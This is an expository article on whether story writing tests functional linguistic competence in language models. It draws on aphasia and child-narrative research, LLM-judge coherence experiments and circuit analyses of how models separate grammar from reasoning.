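# Storytelling as a test of functional linguistic competence in language models

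## Grammar, language use and what writing a story demands

Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as explain, make a request, persuade, or tell someone what happened yesterday. Researchers contrast it with formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns. This distinction has become important in studying large language models (LLMs), computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. LLMs easily write grammatical prose, but researchers disagree about what else that prose is evidence of. Some propose story writing as a test of functional competence, because a text can be grammatical throughout and still fail as a story.

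Here is an invented example:

> Ada baked a cake for her brother Jonas and wanted it to be a surprise. While he was at work she locked the cake in the cellar and dropped the only key into a blue jar. Nine guests were coming, so with Jonas and herself she needed twelve plates. She put the candles in the hot oven to keep them firm. At six Jonas came home and went straight to the cellar door, eager to see the cake that Ada had hidden there. Ada took the key out of her coat pocket and let him in.

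The story is grammatical, but it is inconsistent with several facts: nine guests, Ada and Jonas need eleven plates; wax melts in a hot oven; the key was in the jar; and Jonas was at work and nobody told him about the cake. Ada also opens the door herself, although she wanted to surprise him.

Several of these faults depend on more than one sentence. "Ada took the key out of her coat pocket and let him in" is good English, and it would be consistent with this story if an earlier line had Ada move the key to her coat. A grammatical mistake such as "Ada take the key" is wrong in standard English whatever comes before it.

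### The two competences

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) introduced the two terms in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, and the 2024 journal version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* keeps them. They define formal competence as knowledge of how a language builds its words, what the words mean, and which rules and statistical patterns govern how they combine. For example, an English speaker uses a plural verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before it. The same speaker also knows that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

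Functional competence consists of the abilities that people need when they use language in real circumstances and that are not specific to language. Counting plates is one. Ada could do it silently, with her fingers, or in a country whose language she does not speak. (Linguists also use "competence" for what a speaker knows, as against "performance", what the speaker does on a given occasion. Mahowald and colleagues do not mean that contrast.)

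Translation is a quick way to tell formal and functional competence apart. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on multiword expressions, points out that formal competence differs from language to language, while a bilingual person can bring the same functional skills to both languages. Translating Ada's story into Finnish would change every word ending and most of the word order, but the candles in it would still melt.

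### Four abilities and the faults they prevent

Mahowald and colleagues name four functional domains and hold that an ordinary conversation calls on all of them.

Formal reasoning covers logic, mathematics, computational thinking and solving new problems. Despite its name, it belongs to functional competence. The error about the twelve plates is a failure of this kind. Even when a problem is presented in words, formal reasoning in people engages the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions active in many difficult tasks.

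World knowledge means facts and common sense about people, objects and events. For example, someone who puts candles in an oven to keep them firm doesn't know that heat softens wax. Text is an incomplete source of such knowledge because people write about what is new or unusual and rarely record what everybody knows.

The problem with the key is one of situation modelling. A situation model is a running mental record of a story. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) describes its contents as the characters, their goals, where they are, and how events connect in time and by cause. Entity tracking means keeping the state of each person and object correct as the text changes it. Ada's last sentence fits the one before it, since a man stands at a locked door and a woman produces a key, but it clashes with a much earlier sentence. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating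 Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) calls the fit between neighbouring sentences local coherence and the fit with earlier information that is no longer active global coherence. It describes reading experiments by Albrecht and O'Brien in 1993, in which people noticed a global clash at once, even when neighbouring sentences agreed. A line explaining the clash away reduced the disruption but did not remove it.

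Social reasoning, the remaining domain, concerns what other people know, want and intend. Jonas walks to the cellar with knowledge he cannot have. Psychologists use a similar situation as a standard test: one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the person taking the test must say where the absent character will look for it. Ada's lost motive also falls under social reasoning. The domains overlap. To see that Jonas cannot know about the cake, a reader must remember that he was at work, which is situation modelling. Mahowald and colleagues say the psychologists' task involves situation modelling too.

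### Where meaning and pragmatics belong

People use "semantics" for two things, which Mahowald and colleagues classify differently. The first is linguistic meaning, which includes the meanings of words such as "key" and "jar" and of the phrases that words form. They count this as formal competence because the brain's language regions respond both to the meanings of single words and to their combination. The second is general conceptual knowledge, which a picture can call up as readily as a sentence, and they count this as functional competence. Their evidence includes people with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, who can still speak but struggle to say what colour a pumpkin usually is, even when the question is presented as a picture.

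So the meaning of "candle" is formal knowledge, and the fact that candles melt is functional knowledge. But it is unclear whether someone who doesn't know that candles are made of wax knows what the word means. Casto, writing with Fedorenko, Ivanova and Kanwisher, who also co-wrote the original paper, concedes that the boundary is "somewhat elusive, especially with respect to meaning".

Pragmatics is the way speakers convey and hearers infer more than the literal meaning of words. Mahowald and colleagues borrow an example from Wittgenstein, the one-word utterance "Water!", which means something different when said by a person dying of thirst, a hiker who has spotted a stream or an impatient diner. Working out which meaning is intended probably engages the language regions and several other parts of the brain, so some kinds of pragmatic inference may count as formal and others as functional.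 The paper does not classify each kind and discusses only the part of pragmatics that needs social reasoning. If Jonas offers to fetch wine from the cellar and Ada quickly says "I'll go", a hearer who wonders why she said it is using social reasoning.

### The brain evidence and two fallacies

The reason for separating grammar from language use comes from neuroscience. Brain imaging has identified a network of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people read, listen or speak but is largely inactive during arithmetic, music or logical reasoning. Two of its limits matter for stories. According to Casto and colleagues, it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so it should respond no differently to an implausible detail such as candles in an oven. It also does not seem to track structure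 above the level of the clause. Another network appears to process longer stretches of meaning, and it also follows stories without words, such as silent films.

The other half of the evidence comes from brain damage. People with global aphasia, usually after a large stroke, lose nearly all ability to produce and understand language, yet some can still play chess, do sums, compose music and cope with complicated social situations. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) tested two men with global aphasia on line drawings of simple events, half of them plausible (a police officer arrests a criminal) and half with the roles reversed. When asked whether a drawing was plausible, the men were right 91.0% and 84.6% of the time, against 95.7% for healthy people of similar age. A second task used the same drawings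 but added a written sentence and asked whether it matched the drawing. The men scored 60.8% and 46.4% on this task, where guessing gives about 50%, while the healthy group scored 98.3%.

That is strong evidence that a person can grasp who did what to whom without working grammar. But it comes from only two patients and concerns single events, which are much simpler than a story. In a companion experiment, healthy volunteers' language regions were active while they judged the pictures, so language may well help with the task even if it is not necessary. Some neuroscientists go further and hold that the whole brain takes part in language. Patients' own storytelling is a closer test of the distinction.

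Mahowald and colleagues argue that separating language from thought exposes two mistakes. The first, "good at language -> good at thought", is to read a long, fluent passage and conclude that its writer must have knowledge and be able to reason. This inference is usually right about people, which is why it is tempting to make about machines. The second, "bad at thought -> bad at language", is to notice an error in a story, such as a key in the wrong pocket, and conclude that the program is no good as a model of English. The second claim is the contrapositive of the first, so the two are logically equivalent, although enthusiasts tend to make the first mistake and sceptics the second. They also mention a related mistake that hurts people, which is to assume that non-native speakers or people with speech disorders are less intelligent than they are.

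As a remedy, they propose better benchmarks that measure formal and functional competence separately. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a fixed way of scoring. To understand what this involves, one needs to know how a language model learns.

### How models learn and how researchers score them

The basic method for training a language model is next-word prediction. Given the beginning of a text, such as "Ada took the key out of her", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model repeats this step over a very large body of text.

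Almost every sentence contains evidence of grammar, so a model has many chances to learn it. The location of Ada's key, however, depends on a single earlier sentence in the story. That sentence makes "jar" the right answer, and a model has to give it more weight than the general tendency in English for keys to come out of pockets. The method doesn't rule this out, and Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from text alone. Whether current models have done so is a separate, empirical question.

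After pretraining, developers usually train a model further. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole answer and receives a score for it, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from another program. Unlike in next-word prediction, the score can apply to the text as a whole, so a story could lose marks for the key even though each word was likely to follow the last.

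Researchers test formal competence mainly with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and the unacceptable "The truck has ever tipped over." A model gets the item right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *BLiMP* (2019), the usual benchmark for English, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates. Mahowald and colleagues report that a model trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86% on it, compared with 89% for people. The model was an entry in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest for models trained on that amount of language.

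Functional competence is harder to isolate. Mahowald and colleagues argue that models can often pass common-sense tests using shallow shortcuts, that the tests also require some unstated level of grammar, and that many of them mix several functional abilities. Measuring grammar and functional abilities separately can still be informative. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* tested a model at successive points in its training. The acceptability of its sentences rose sharply between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens, with no similar jump in its scores in school mathematics and common-sense knowledge.

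de Langis and colleagues carried the idea of the minimal pair over to stories. They used 25 pairs of short narratives, 18 of them from earlier research on human readers, that are almost word for word the same. In one version Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger; in the other nothing earlier rules the cheeseburger out. All the stories are grammatical, so a difference in a model's response must have some other source. They first measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a given model, and in every model the critical sentence was more unexpected in the contradictory version.

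They then used the models as LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to mark a text, often against a written scale. Here the top mark was seven, for full coherence. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The best of the six models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave averages of 6.47 and 4.61. So a trace of the contradiction was present inside the models, but it barely affected most of their marks. These models are small or ageing, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. It does show that a judge can give an incoherent story a high mark.

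### The case for story writing

In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model using scores given to its stories. They chose storytelling because they think it requires functional competence.

Ada's story shows that fluent grammar is not enough, since a writer with perfect command of English sentences could still lose track of the key. If neuroscientists are right that the language network handles little more than a clause at a time, something else must hold a story together, even one of six sentences. Mayer Martins and colleagues single out entity tracking as a weakness of fluent models.

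Writing a story takes several functional abilities at once. In an early version of this claim, Riedl (2014) wrote in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* that making up a story takes common-sense knowledge, planning, theory of mind (the ability to reason about other minds), reasoning about emotions, and a plan for how to tell it, as well as language processing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Writing creativity, cohesion, and formal linguistic competence in LLMs*, make a similar point about continuing somebody else's story, which the writer must first understand in terms of space, time, causality, intention and its main characters. In Ada's story, these elements depend on one another. Ada hides the cake because she wants a surprise, and she can hide it only because Jonas is out. If he knows about it, there is no surprise and no reason to lock the door.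 A model might pass separate tests on locations and beliefs and still be unable to combine the two in a plot.

Finally, the writer has to produce the content. In a multiple-choice test, the examiner supplies the key, the jar and the question, and one of the listed answers is correct. A storyteller has to supply everything, and each invented detail, such as the jar in Ada's story, restricts what can happen later.

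Riedl's test was meant to make this demand hard to avoid. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. His example has a boy who falls in love, aliens who abduct him, and a girl who saves the world with a talking cat. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The story only has to meet the constraints at the level of an unskilled human, and is not scored on beauty. To compare systems, each evaluator sets one constraint, then two, then three, and so on until the system fails. If the system first fails evaluator *i* at test number *nᵢ*, its score is the sum of all the *nᵢ* divided by the number of evaluators. A system that fails three evaluators at the fourth, fifth and ninth tests scores 6. Unusual constraints make it difficult to pass by retrieving an existing story, but they do not rule out clever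 recombination of familiar ones.

### Where the case is weak

A story tests several abilities at once, which is a strength and also the main problem. Mahowald and colleagues asked for tests that separate the components of language use, but a story combines them. If a model's story gets a poor mark, the cause could be arithmetic, a forgotten jar, or a misjudged motive, and no one can tell which from the mark alone. A good mark is also hard to interpret, because a writer can avoid difficult material. A story about one person on an empty beach has few objects to lose track of and no beliefs to confuse. Fiction also allows things that would be errors elsewhere. If Jonas knew something he had no way of learning, two more sentences could establish that he reads minds.

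Mayer Martins and colleagues describe functional competence as "coherent, pragmatic, and creative use of language" and cite Mahowald and colleagues for it, but the original paper lists neither storytelling nor creativity among its domains. Coherence and pragmatics are easy to defend, because coherence relies on situation modelling and much of pragmatics is social reasoning. Creativity does not clearly fit any of the four domains. Putting the key in the right place would not make Ada's story more original, and a stale story can still be consistent in every detail. A creativity score may be worth having, but treating it as a score for functional competence requires a separate argument.

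Much then depends on how the stories are assessed. Zhang and colleagues had four older models, including GPT-4, continue one English and one Chinese story, and used software to assess the results. The software measured cohesion, the visible links between parts of a text, by counting such things as repeated nouns and connecting words. Ada's story should score well on a count like that because the cake, the key, the cellar and Jonas keep coming back, but a high score wouldn't show that the story is coherent. The rankings also differed by language. The models with mainly Chinese training data led on repetition and connectives in English, while the GPT models led on every cohesion measure in Chinese. If functional skills carry over between languages, as they do for a bilingual person, this pattern suggests that the counts reflect a good deal of linguistic form, though one story per language is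 too little evidence to establish that.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, raise a difficulty that no choice of story removes. They find the distinction between the two competences useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain. But a person with aphasia can show thought without language, by composing music for example, whereas tests of a language model's common sense or social reasoning have to go through words. Nobody knows how much of a correct answer the model owes to associations between the words of the question and the words of the reply. They also object to treating thought as something a system either has or lacks, since people are good at some kinds and bad at others, and they recommend many samples and reworded versions of each item over a single pass or fail. For story tests that means reading a good many stories about Ada, with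 the key in a different place each time.

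## When grammar and coherence come apart in people's stories

For practical reasons, psychologists and speech therapists scored grammar and storytelling separately decades before anyone did so with language models. A therapist needs to know whether a stroke patient can no longer find the words for a story or can no longer keep track of it. A teacher needs to know whether a bilingual child who tells a sparse story in English has a language disorder or just hasn't heard much English.

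### Three groups of patients

In *Patterns of Discourse Production among Neurological Patients with Fluent Language Disorders*, Glosser and Deser (1990) recorded 27 patients and 17 healthy people talking about their own lives. The patients were in three groups of nine, with similar severity ratings on a standard aphasia examination.

One group had fluent aphasia after a single stroke in the left half of the brain. People with this condition speak fluently but often use wrong or vague words. Another group had probable Alzheimer's disease, which harms memory, attention and planning but usually spares the brain's language areas in its early stages. The remaining nine had a severe closed head injury, a blow that damages the brain without piercing the skull, and had problems both with language and with memory, attention and planning. Glosser and Deser therefore expected the aphasia group to do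 badly on sentences, the Alzheimer's group on coherence, and the head injury group on both.

An interviewer asked each person to describe their family and then a past job, and otherwise said little more than "What else did you do?" The groups averaged between 432 and 529 words, with no reliable difference between them.

Glosser and Deser divided each transcript into units of roughly one main clause and anything attached to it. For grammar, they counted missing subjects, verbs and endings and measured how deeply speakers nested clauses. They also counted wrong words, garbled words and vague ones such as "stuff". For cohesion, they checked whether a word such as "she" had a clear referent in the previous three units.

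Coherence required more judgement. Two raters gave each unit two marks from one to five, ignoring mistakes in grammar or wording. The local mark measured the unit's connection with the utterance just before it. The global mark measured its connection with the topic the interviewer had raised, not its agreement with earlier facts. One patient with Alzheimer's began an answer about work with "I was mostly into retailing type of work", which got five on both. The next remark, about not marrying until thirty-six, got one on both. "And I had a child right away" then got five for local coherence, because it follows naturally from the marriage, and one for global coherence, because it has nothing to do with work.

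Compared with the healthy speakers, the groups did as follows:

| Group | Grammar | Words | Cohesion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent aphasia | Simpler sentences, more omissions | More wrong and vague words | More unclear references | No reliable difference |
| Alzheimer's disease | No reliable difference | More vague words | No reliable difference | Lower, mainly global |
| Closed head injury | More omissions, normal complexity | More wrong words | No reliable difference | Lower, both local and global |

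The Alzheimer's group kept their grammar but lost the topic, the opposite of the aphasia group. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as good evidence that two abilities are at least partly separate. The Alzheimer's results make it unlikely that grammar is simply harder than staying on topic and so is affected first by any brain damage. The aphasia results alone would have left that explanation open.

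Glosser and Deser had only nine patients per group, though, so they could easily have missed a modest loss of coherence in aphasia. The two raters agreed on 79% of coherence marks, compared with 93% for errors of grammar and wording, and one rater knew each speaker's group.

Glosser and Deser showed that grammar can be impaired separately from the ability to stay on topic, but staying on topic is only one part of coherence. The story about Ada's cake would score very well on their scale despite the wrong number of plates, because every sentence is about the cake, the party or Jonas. A later comparison of mildly impaired patients, *Discourse in fluent aphasia and Alzheimer's disease*, comes closer to testing functional competence. In that study, the aphasia group did worse at putting things into words, and the Alzheimer's group did worse at drawing inferences.

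The cohesion results are relevant to anyone who scores stories with software. People with aphasia used more unclear references but stayed on topic, while the other two groups went off topic even though their pronouns were clear. Glosser and Deser also ran a factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together. It grouped unclear references with wrong and vague words, so unclear references probably reflect trouble finding a noun. Clear links, such as repeated nouns, were associated with coherence, but they didn't distinguish the patients who had lost coherence from healthy speakers.

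### Whether aphasia spares the plot

Talking about a past job is in one respect easier than telling a story, because the speaker can list facts without making one event lead to the next. Ulatowska and colleagues had already studied narratives in 1981, and *Main Concept, Sequencing, and Story Grammar Analyses of Cinderella Narratives* (Richardson, Dalton and colleagues, 2021) describes the early findings. Ten people with fairly mild aphasia all produced narratives with a setting, a complicating event and a resolution, in the right order. Ulatowska's group then studied fifteen moderately impaired people, who produced fewer settings and resolutions and so fewer complete episodes. The group still concluded that narrative structure had survived.

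Richardson and colleagues' own results look much worse. They analysed Cinderella stories told by 370 people with aphasia and 110 people without brain injury after looking through a picture book with the words covered. They divided the tale into five episodes and gave a point for each of three parts in an episode: the event that starts it, what a character attempts, and the result. The healthy group averaged 11.6 out of 15 and the aphasia group 5.5. Even people whose aphasia was too mild for the standard test to detect averaged 9.2.

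It would be hasty to conclude that aphasia destroys the plot. Someone who can't find any words for the slipper or the prince gets no points for them, however well she remembers the story. The scores for order are helpful here. Richardson and colleagues had a checklist of 34 plot points, and gave three marks for each one in its proper place, fewer for one out of place and none for one that the speaker left out. Dividing the average order score by the average number of plot points attempted gives about 2.9 marks out of three in both groups. So people with aphasia told less than half as much of the story, but they told it in nearly perfect order. (A shorter story does offer fewer chances to get the order wrong.)

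Richardson and colleagues also describe a picture-description study by Hameister and Nickels, who gave credit for pointing as well as for speech. Half of their 50 participants with aphasia expressed notably fewer of the main ideas, but only nine differed reliably from healthy people in the order in which they expressed them. However, *Evaluating informative content and global coherence in fluent and non-fluent aphasia* (2019) cites findings that people with aphasia also have trouble keeping to one theme. Mild aphasia probably leaves the plan of a story largely intact, but people with severe aphasia express too little of the story for anyone to be sure.

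### Scoring children's stories

Researchers who study children call the two levels microstructure and macrostructure. Microstructure is the words and sentences of a story, commonly measured by the number of different words, average utterance length and the use of subordinate clauses. Macrostructure is the organisation of the whole story.

To compare children, researchers need them all to tell the same story in their own words. Many use the "frog story", a wordless picture book about a boy who looks for his runaway frog. *MAIN*, the Multilingual Assessment Instrument for Narratives (Gagarina, Klop and colleagues, 2019), provides four shorter stories of six pictures each. The child picks one of three envelopes, which all contain the same pictures, and believes that the examiner doesn't know which story is coming. This gives the child a reason to explain everything.

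In one of the stories, a cat leaps at a butterfly and lands in a bush. This startles a boy on his way back from fishing, who drops his ball in the water. While he pulls it out with his rod, the cat eats one of his fish. Here is an invented telling by a young child:

> One day a cat see a butterfly. He want to catch it. He jump up. The butterfly fly away. Then boy ball fall in water. He want to get it back. He pull it with a stick. He get it. He happy. The cat eat the fish.

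The microstructure is weak. The story has 47 words, 30 of them different, and averages 4.7 words per sentence. It has no subordinate clause with a subject of its own, and all ten sentences have a faulty or missing verb.

For macrostructure, Gagarina and colleagues allow 17 points. Two are for the setting (one for time, one for place), and each of the three episodes can earn five:

| Element | Cat and butterfly | Boy and ball | Cat and fish |
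|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | "a cat see a butterfly" | none | none |
| Goal | "want to catch it" | "want to get it back" | none |
| Attempt | "jump up" | "pull it with a stick" | none |
| Outcome | "fly away" | "get it" | "eat the fish" |
| Reaction | none | "He happy" | none |
| Points | 4 | 4 | 1 |

"One day" adds a point for time, bringing the total to 10 out of 17. The ball falling into the water earns no points, because the initiating event has to be something the boy sees or feels. Another child might describe the pictures in flawless sentences, such as "A cat is standing beside a bush, and a boy is carrying a ball." That child would score higher on grammar but could still get almost no points for the story.

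This scheme would also miss most of what is wrong with Ada's story. It gives credit for parts that are present but deducts nothing for contradictions, such as when a child has the cat eat the fish and then has the boy carry the same fish home.

In *Shared and divergent patterns in narrative skills*, Hayes and Kan (2026) used this instrument with 28 Japanese–English bilingual children and 28 children who spoke only English, aged three to eight. The bilingual children heard about half as much English at home, 8.6 hours a week compared with 16.5. Overall, the groups differed reliably in the number of different words they used but not in macrostructure or any other measure, as we would expect if children can bring the same sense of story to either language. But the children had just heard the examiner tell the story, so a good macrostructure score may partly reflect memory.

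Evidence from children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language, is less consistent. According to *Beyond Language Scores*, some studies of bilingual children with the disorder found weaker macrostructure and others found no difference, perhaps because the studies used different pictures and scoring methods.

### The brain evidence and its critics

Glosser and Deser guessed that the right hemisphere, or systems spread widely across the brain, might keep a speaker on topic. Brain imaging has since made a more specific answer possible. Researchers find the regions that respond to language in a particular person, then check whether those regions also respond when that person does another task in the scanner. Mahowald and colleagues report that the language regions do not respond when people read computer programs, interpret gestures or think about what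 somebody else believes.

The separate network that Casto and colleagues describe responds to silent films as well as spoken stories, so it presumably tracks events rather than words. This could explain how someone with aphasia can keep a story coherent. The Alzheimer's patients are weaker evidence because the disease harms memory and attention generally, so their wandering stories don't show that any particular network for stories had failed.

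Other neuroscientists dispute this map. Murphy and Woolnough (2024) argue that the language network varies more from place to place than the single-system picture suggests. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) want to define language networks by connections that reach beyond a few localised regions. If they are right, the border between language and the rest of thought is harder to draw on a brain scan. But neither the patients' behaviour nor the case for scoring grammar and coherence separately would change.

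Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) raise a different objection in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*. They argue that even if adults use separate mechanisms for language and thought, this doesn't show that the two develop separately. This seems right, since a child might learn much of what she knows about other people's beliefs from conversation, and decades later keep that knowledge after losing most of her language to a stroke. They also argue that when abilities are separate in atypical brains, this proves that they are integrated in typical ones. That is less convincing, because everyone agrees that healthy people use grammar and knowledge together, and the question is whether one can survive without the other.

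### What carries over to machines

The human findings are a good reason to give a model's story separate marks for grammar and coherence, since either can be poor while the other is good. A small model might write broken sentences with a sound plot, like the child's story about the cat, and a judge put off by the grammar could miss that the plot is sound. Glosser and Deser told their raters to ignore such errors, and people who mark machine stories can easily do the same when they judge coherence.

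The findings do not show that a language model has two separate systems, or that a model that loses track of where the key is in a story has anything in common with a patient who has Alzheimer's. The patient has lost a storytelling ability that the model may never have had.

The objection about development also matters more for machines than for patients. Children see cats chase butterflies before they can describe it, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn about events from the same sentences it learns grammar from. Studies of adult brains can't show whether text is enough to learn about events, or whether the model ends up handling grammar and events in different parts of its network, so researchers have to look inside the models.

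## Whether language models separate grammar from language use

Some people with aphasia can still understand events and tell a story in the right order, which is a large part of the evidence that formal and functional competence are separate. The design of a language model does not require this separation, since the same network produces both verb endings and story details such as the location of a key. But training could still produce separate mechanisms, and Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model might need specialised mechanisms for grammar to use language as people do.

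Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their five formal tasks included continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and giving the plural of the invented word "trult". Of their five functional tasks, one was about capital cities and one about which year comes later. The other three are the closest to storytelling because they required situation modelling. The model had to work out who receives a bottle of water, which object is in a certain box, and what colour a textbook is. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models are generally poor at it, so there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind it.

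### How to find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that is sufficient for a task. The five models are transformers, the standard design for LLMs, and have many components arranged in layers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word. Each component passes its output to the components after it, so a model has a great many connections.

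To find the circuit for the verb task, Hanna and colleagues ran a model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", and recorded every component's output for both. They scored each run as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones, which should be high for the original and low for the corrupted version.

They then estimated how much the score would change if one connection carried its signal from the corrupted sentence while the rest of the model processed the original. The change should be large for a connection that carries the information that there are several keys. Running the model again for every connection would take too long, so they approximated all the effects at once. For each connection, they multiplied the difference between its two signals by the score's sensitivity to that signal. They averaged the sensitivity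 over several points between the original and the corrupted input, because an estimate from a single point is often inaccurate.

The connections with the largest estimated effects, whether they helped or hurt the right answer, formed a candidate circuit. To test it, Hanna and colleagues ran the original sentence again but gave every connection outside the circuit its signal from the corrupted sentence. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are". They measured this as faithfulness:

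faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (whole model's score − corrupted score)

If the whole model scores 0.9 on the original sentence and −0.8 on the corrupted one, and scores 0.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 1.45 divided by 1.7, or about 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The verb circuit contained on average 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for the textbook's colour contained 3.00%.

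In an earlier, cruder test, AlKhamissi and colleagues picked out neurons that responded differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, set them to zero, and found that the model performed worse. Hanna and colleagues object that a few neurons have values up to 20 times larger than their neighbours', so this method is likely to select them whatever their function, and disturbing them harms a model's performance on almost every task. Replacing a signal with one from a similar sentence is less disruptive than setting it to zero.

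### Two comparisons with different answers

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap across all pairs of tasks was 0.11, about what two circuits of 100 connections would have if they shared 20 (20/180). Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit can do another task. For example, they kept only the verb circuit intact and checked whether the model could still name the object in the box.

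If a model had a single system for grammar, its formal circuits should resemble one another and differ from the functional ones. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Overlap gives almost no support to a split between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, "Roses are a type of flower", a formal task, was grouped with the three situation-modelling tasks. Those three had an average overlap of 0.27 with one another, so keeping track of people, boxes and colours may draw on some of the same mechanisms. But when the researchers used cross-task faithfulness, all five formal tasks formed one group, separate from the functional tasks. The same was true when they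 analysed whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

The two measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, even if a few account for most of a circuit's performance. Two circuits might share only 5% of their connections, but if those carry the information that a noun is plural, either circuit could perform much of the other's task. Circuits might also share many connections that hardly matter. Some of the overlap is very general, since every circuit included all the MLPs. Excluding the connections common to all tasks cut each circuit by at least half, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

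Cross-task faithfulness is probably the better guide to whether two tasks work in the same way, because it accounts for how important each connection is. By this measure, a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of a model's performance on another formal task. The brain's language network, by contrast, responds to both sentence structure and word meaning. In these models, the formal tasks have a little more in common with one another than with the functional tasks, but far too little to indicate a grammar system.

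Some of the circuits may also be unreliable. One model got only 42% of the box questions right, and the five models scored between 55% and 79% on who receives the bottle, so the researchers were partly mapping how models fail. All the functional tasks were also posed in words, which might make their circuits look more like grammar circuits than they are. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating random tokens. The overlap between these two tasks and the formal tasks still averaged 0.09, so the wording explains little of the overlap.

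Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the wording more closely. They gave five models an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked them either to calculate the answer or to write the expression out in words. The two instructions produced rather different circuits for the same expression, while calculating with digits and calculating with number words produced similar ones. Arithmetic circuits also did poorly on grammar tasks, and grammar circuits did poorly on arithmetic. Even the circuits for finding the innermost phrase of a sentence and the first step of a sum could not replace each other, although the two tasks look like the same kind of problem.

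That is good evidence that circuits depend on the task and not just the vocabulary. It is weaker evidence for two separate competences, because the circuit for finding the first step of a sum did not fit well with the other arithmetic circuits either. Perhaps models have many fairly separate mechanisms, and the division between formal and functional tasks is only one of several.

A model could clearly separate grammar from language use and still handle grammar quite unlike a person. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". People find these harder as more words come between a noun and its verb, because their memory is limited. After seeing two examples, a model with 70 billion parameters did better than people on nearly all such sentences, probably because it has access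 to every earlier word.

### What models learn first

Another way to look for a split is to follow a model through training. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* followed OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and related its sudden improvement in grammar to human brain activity. Forty-nine English speakers had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in a scanner. The researchers gave OLMo 2 the same text at ten stages of its training and used its internal activity to predict the listeners' brain activity.

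At around 10 billion tokens, the predictions became better for the left half of the brain, which is dominant for language, than for the right. OLMo 2's grammar scores, unlike its other scores, jumped at the same time. In French and Chinese, which made up little of the training text, grammar and the left-right difference both came later. This makes coincidence less likely but does not show that grammar causes the difference. Other research has found that the words in a sentence contribute more than their order to the overall match between models and brains.

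Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested the same model on false beliefs, using 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In one scenario, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, with or without Ed seeing her do it. The text then continues with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the researchers check whether the model gives "hall" or "study" the higher probability. OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief tasks.

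That looks like a large delay, but being above chance means very little here. At the end of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model and its 32-billion-parameter sibling had these scores:

| Did Ed see the move? | Wording | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "goes to get" | 4.2% | 83.3% |
| No | "thinks" | 56.2% | 97.9% |
| Yes | "goes to get" | 100% | 75.0% |
| Yes | "thinks" | 68.8% | 35.4% |

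The smaller model averaged 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the wording was "goes to get", it nearly always chose the keys' real location, regardless of what Ed had seen. Sending Jonas to the cellar in the story about Ada's cake is the same mistake.

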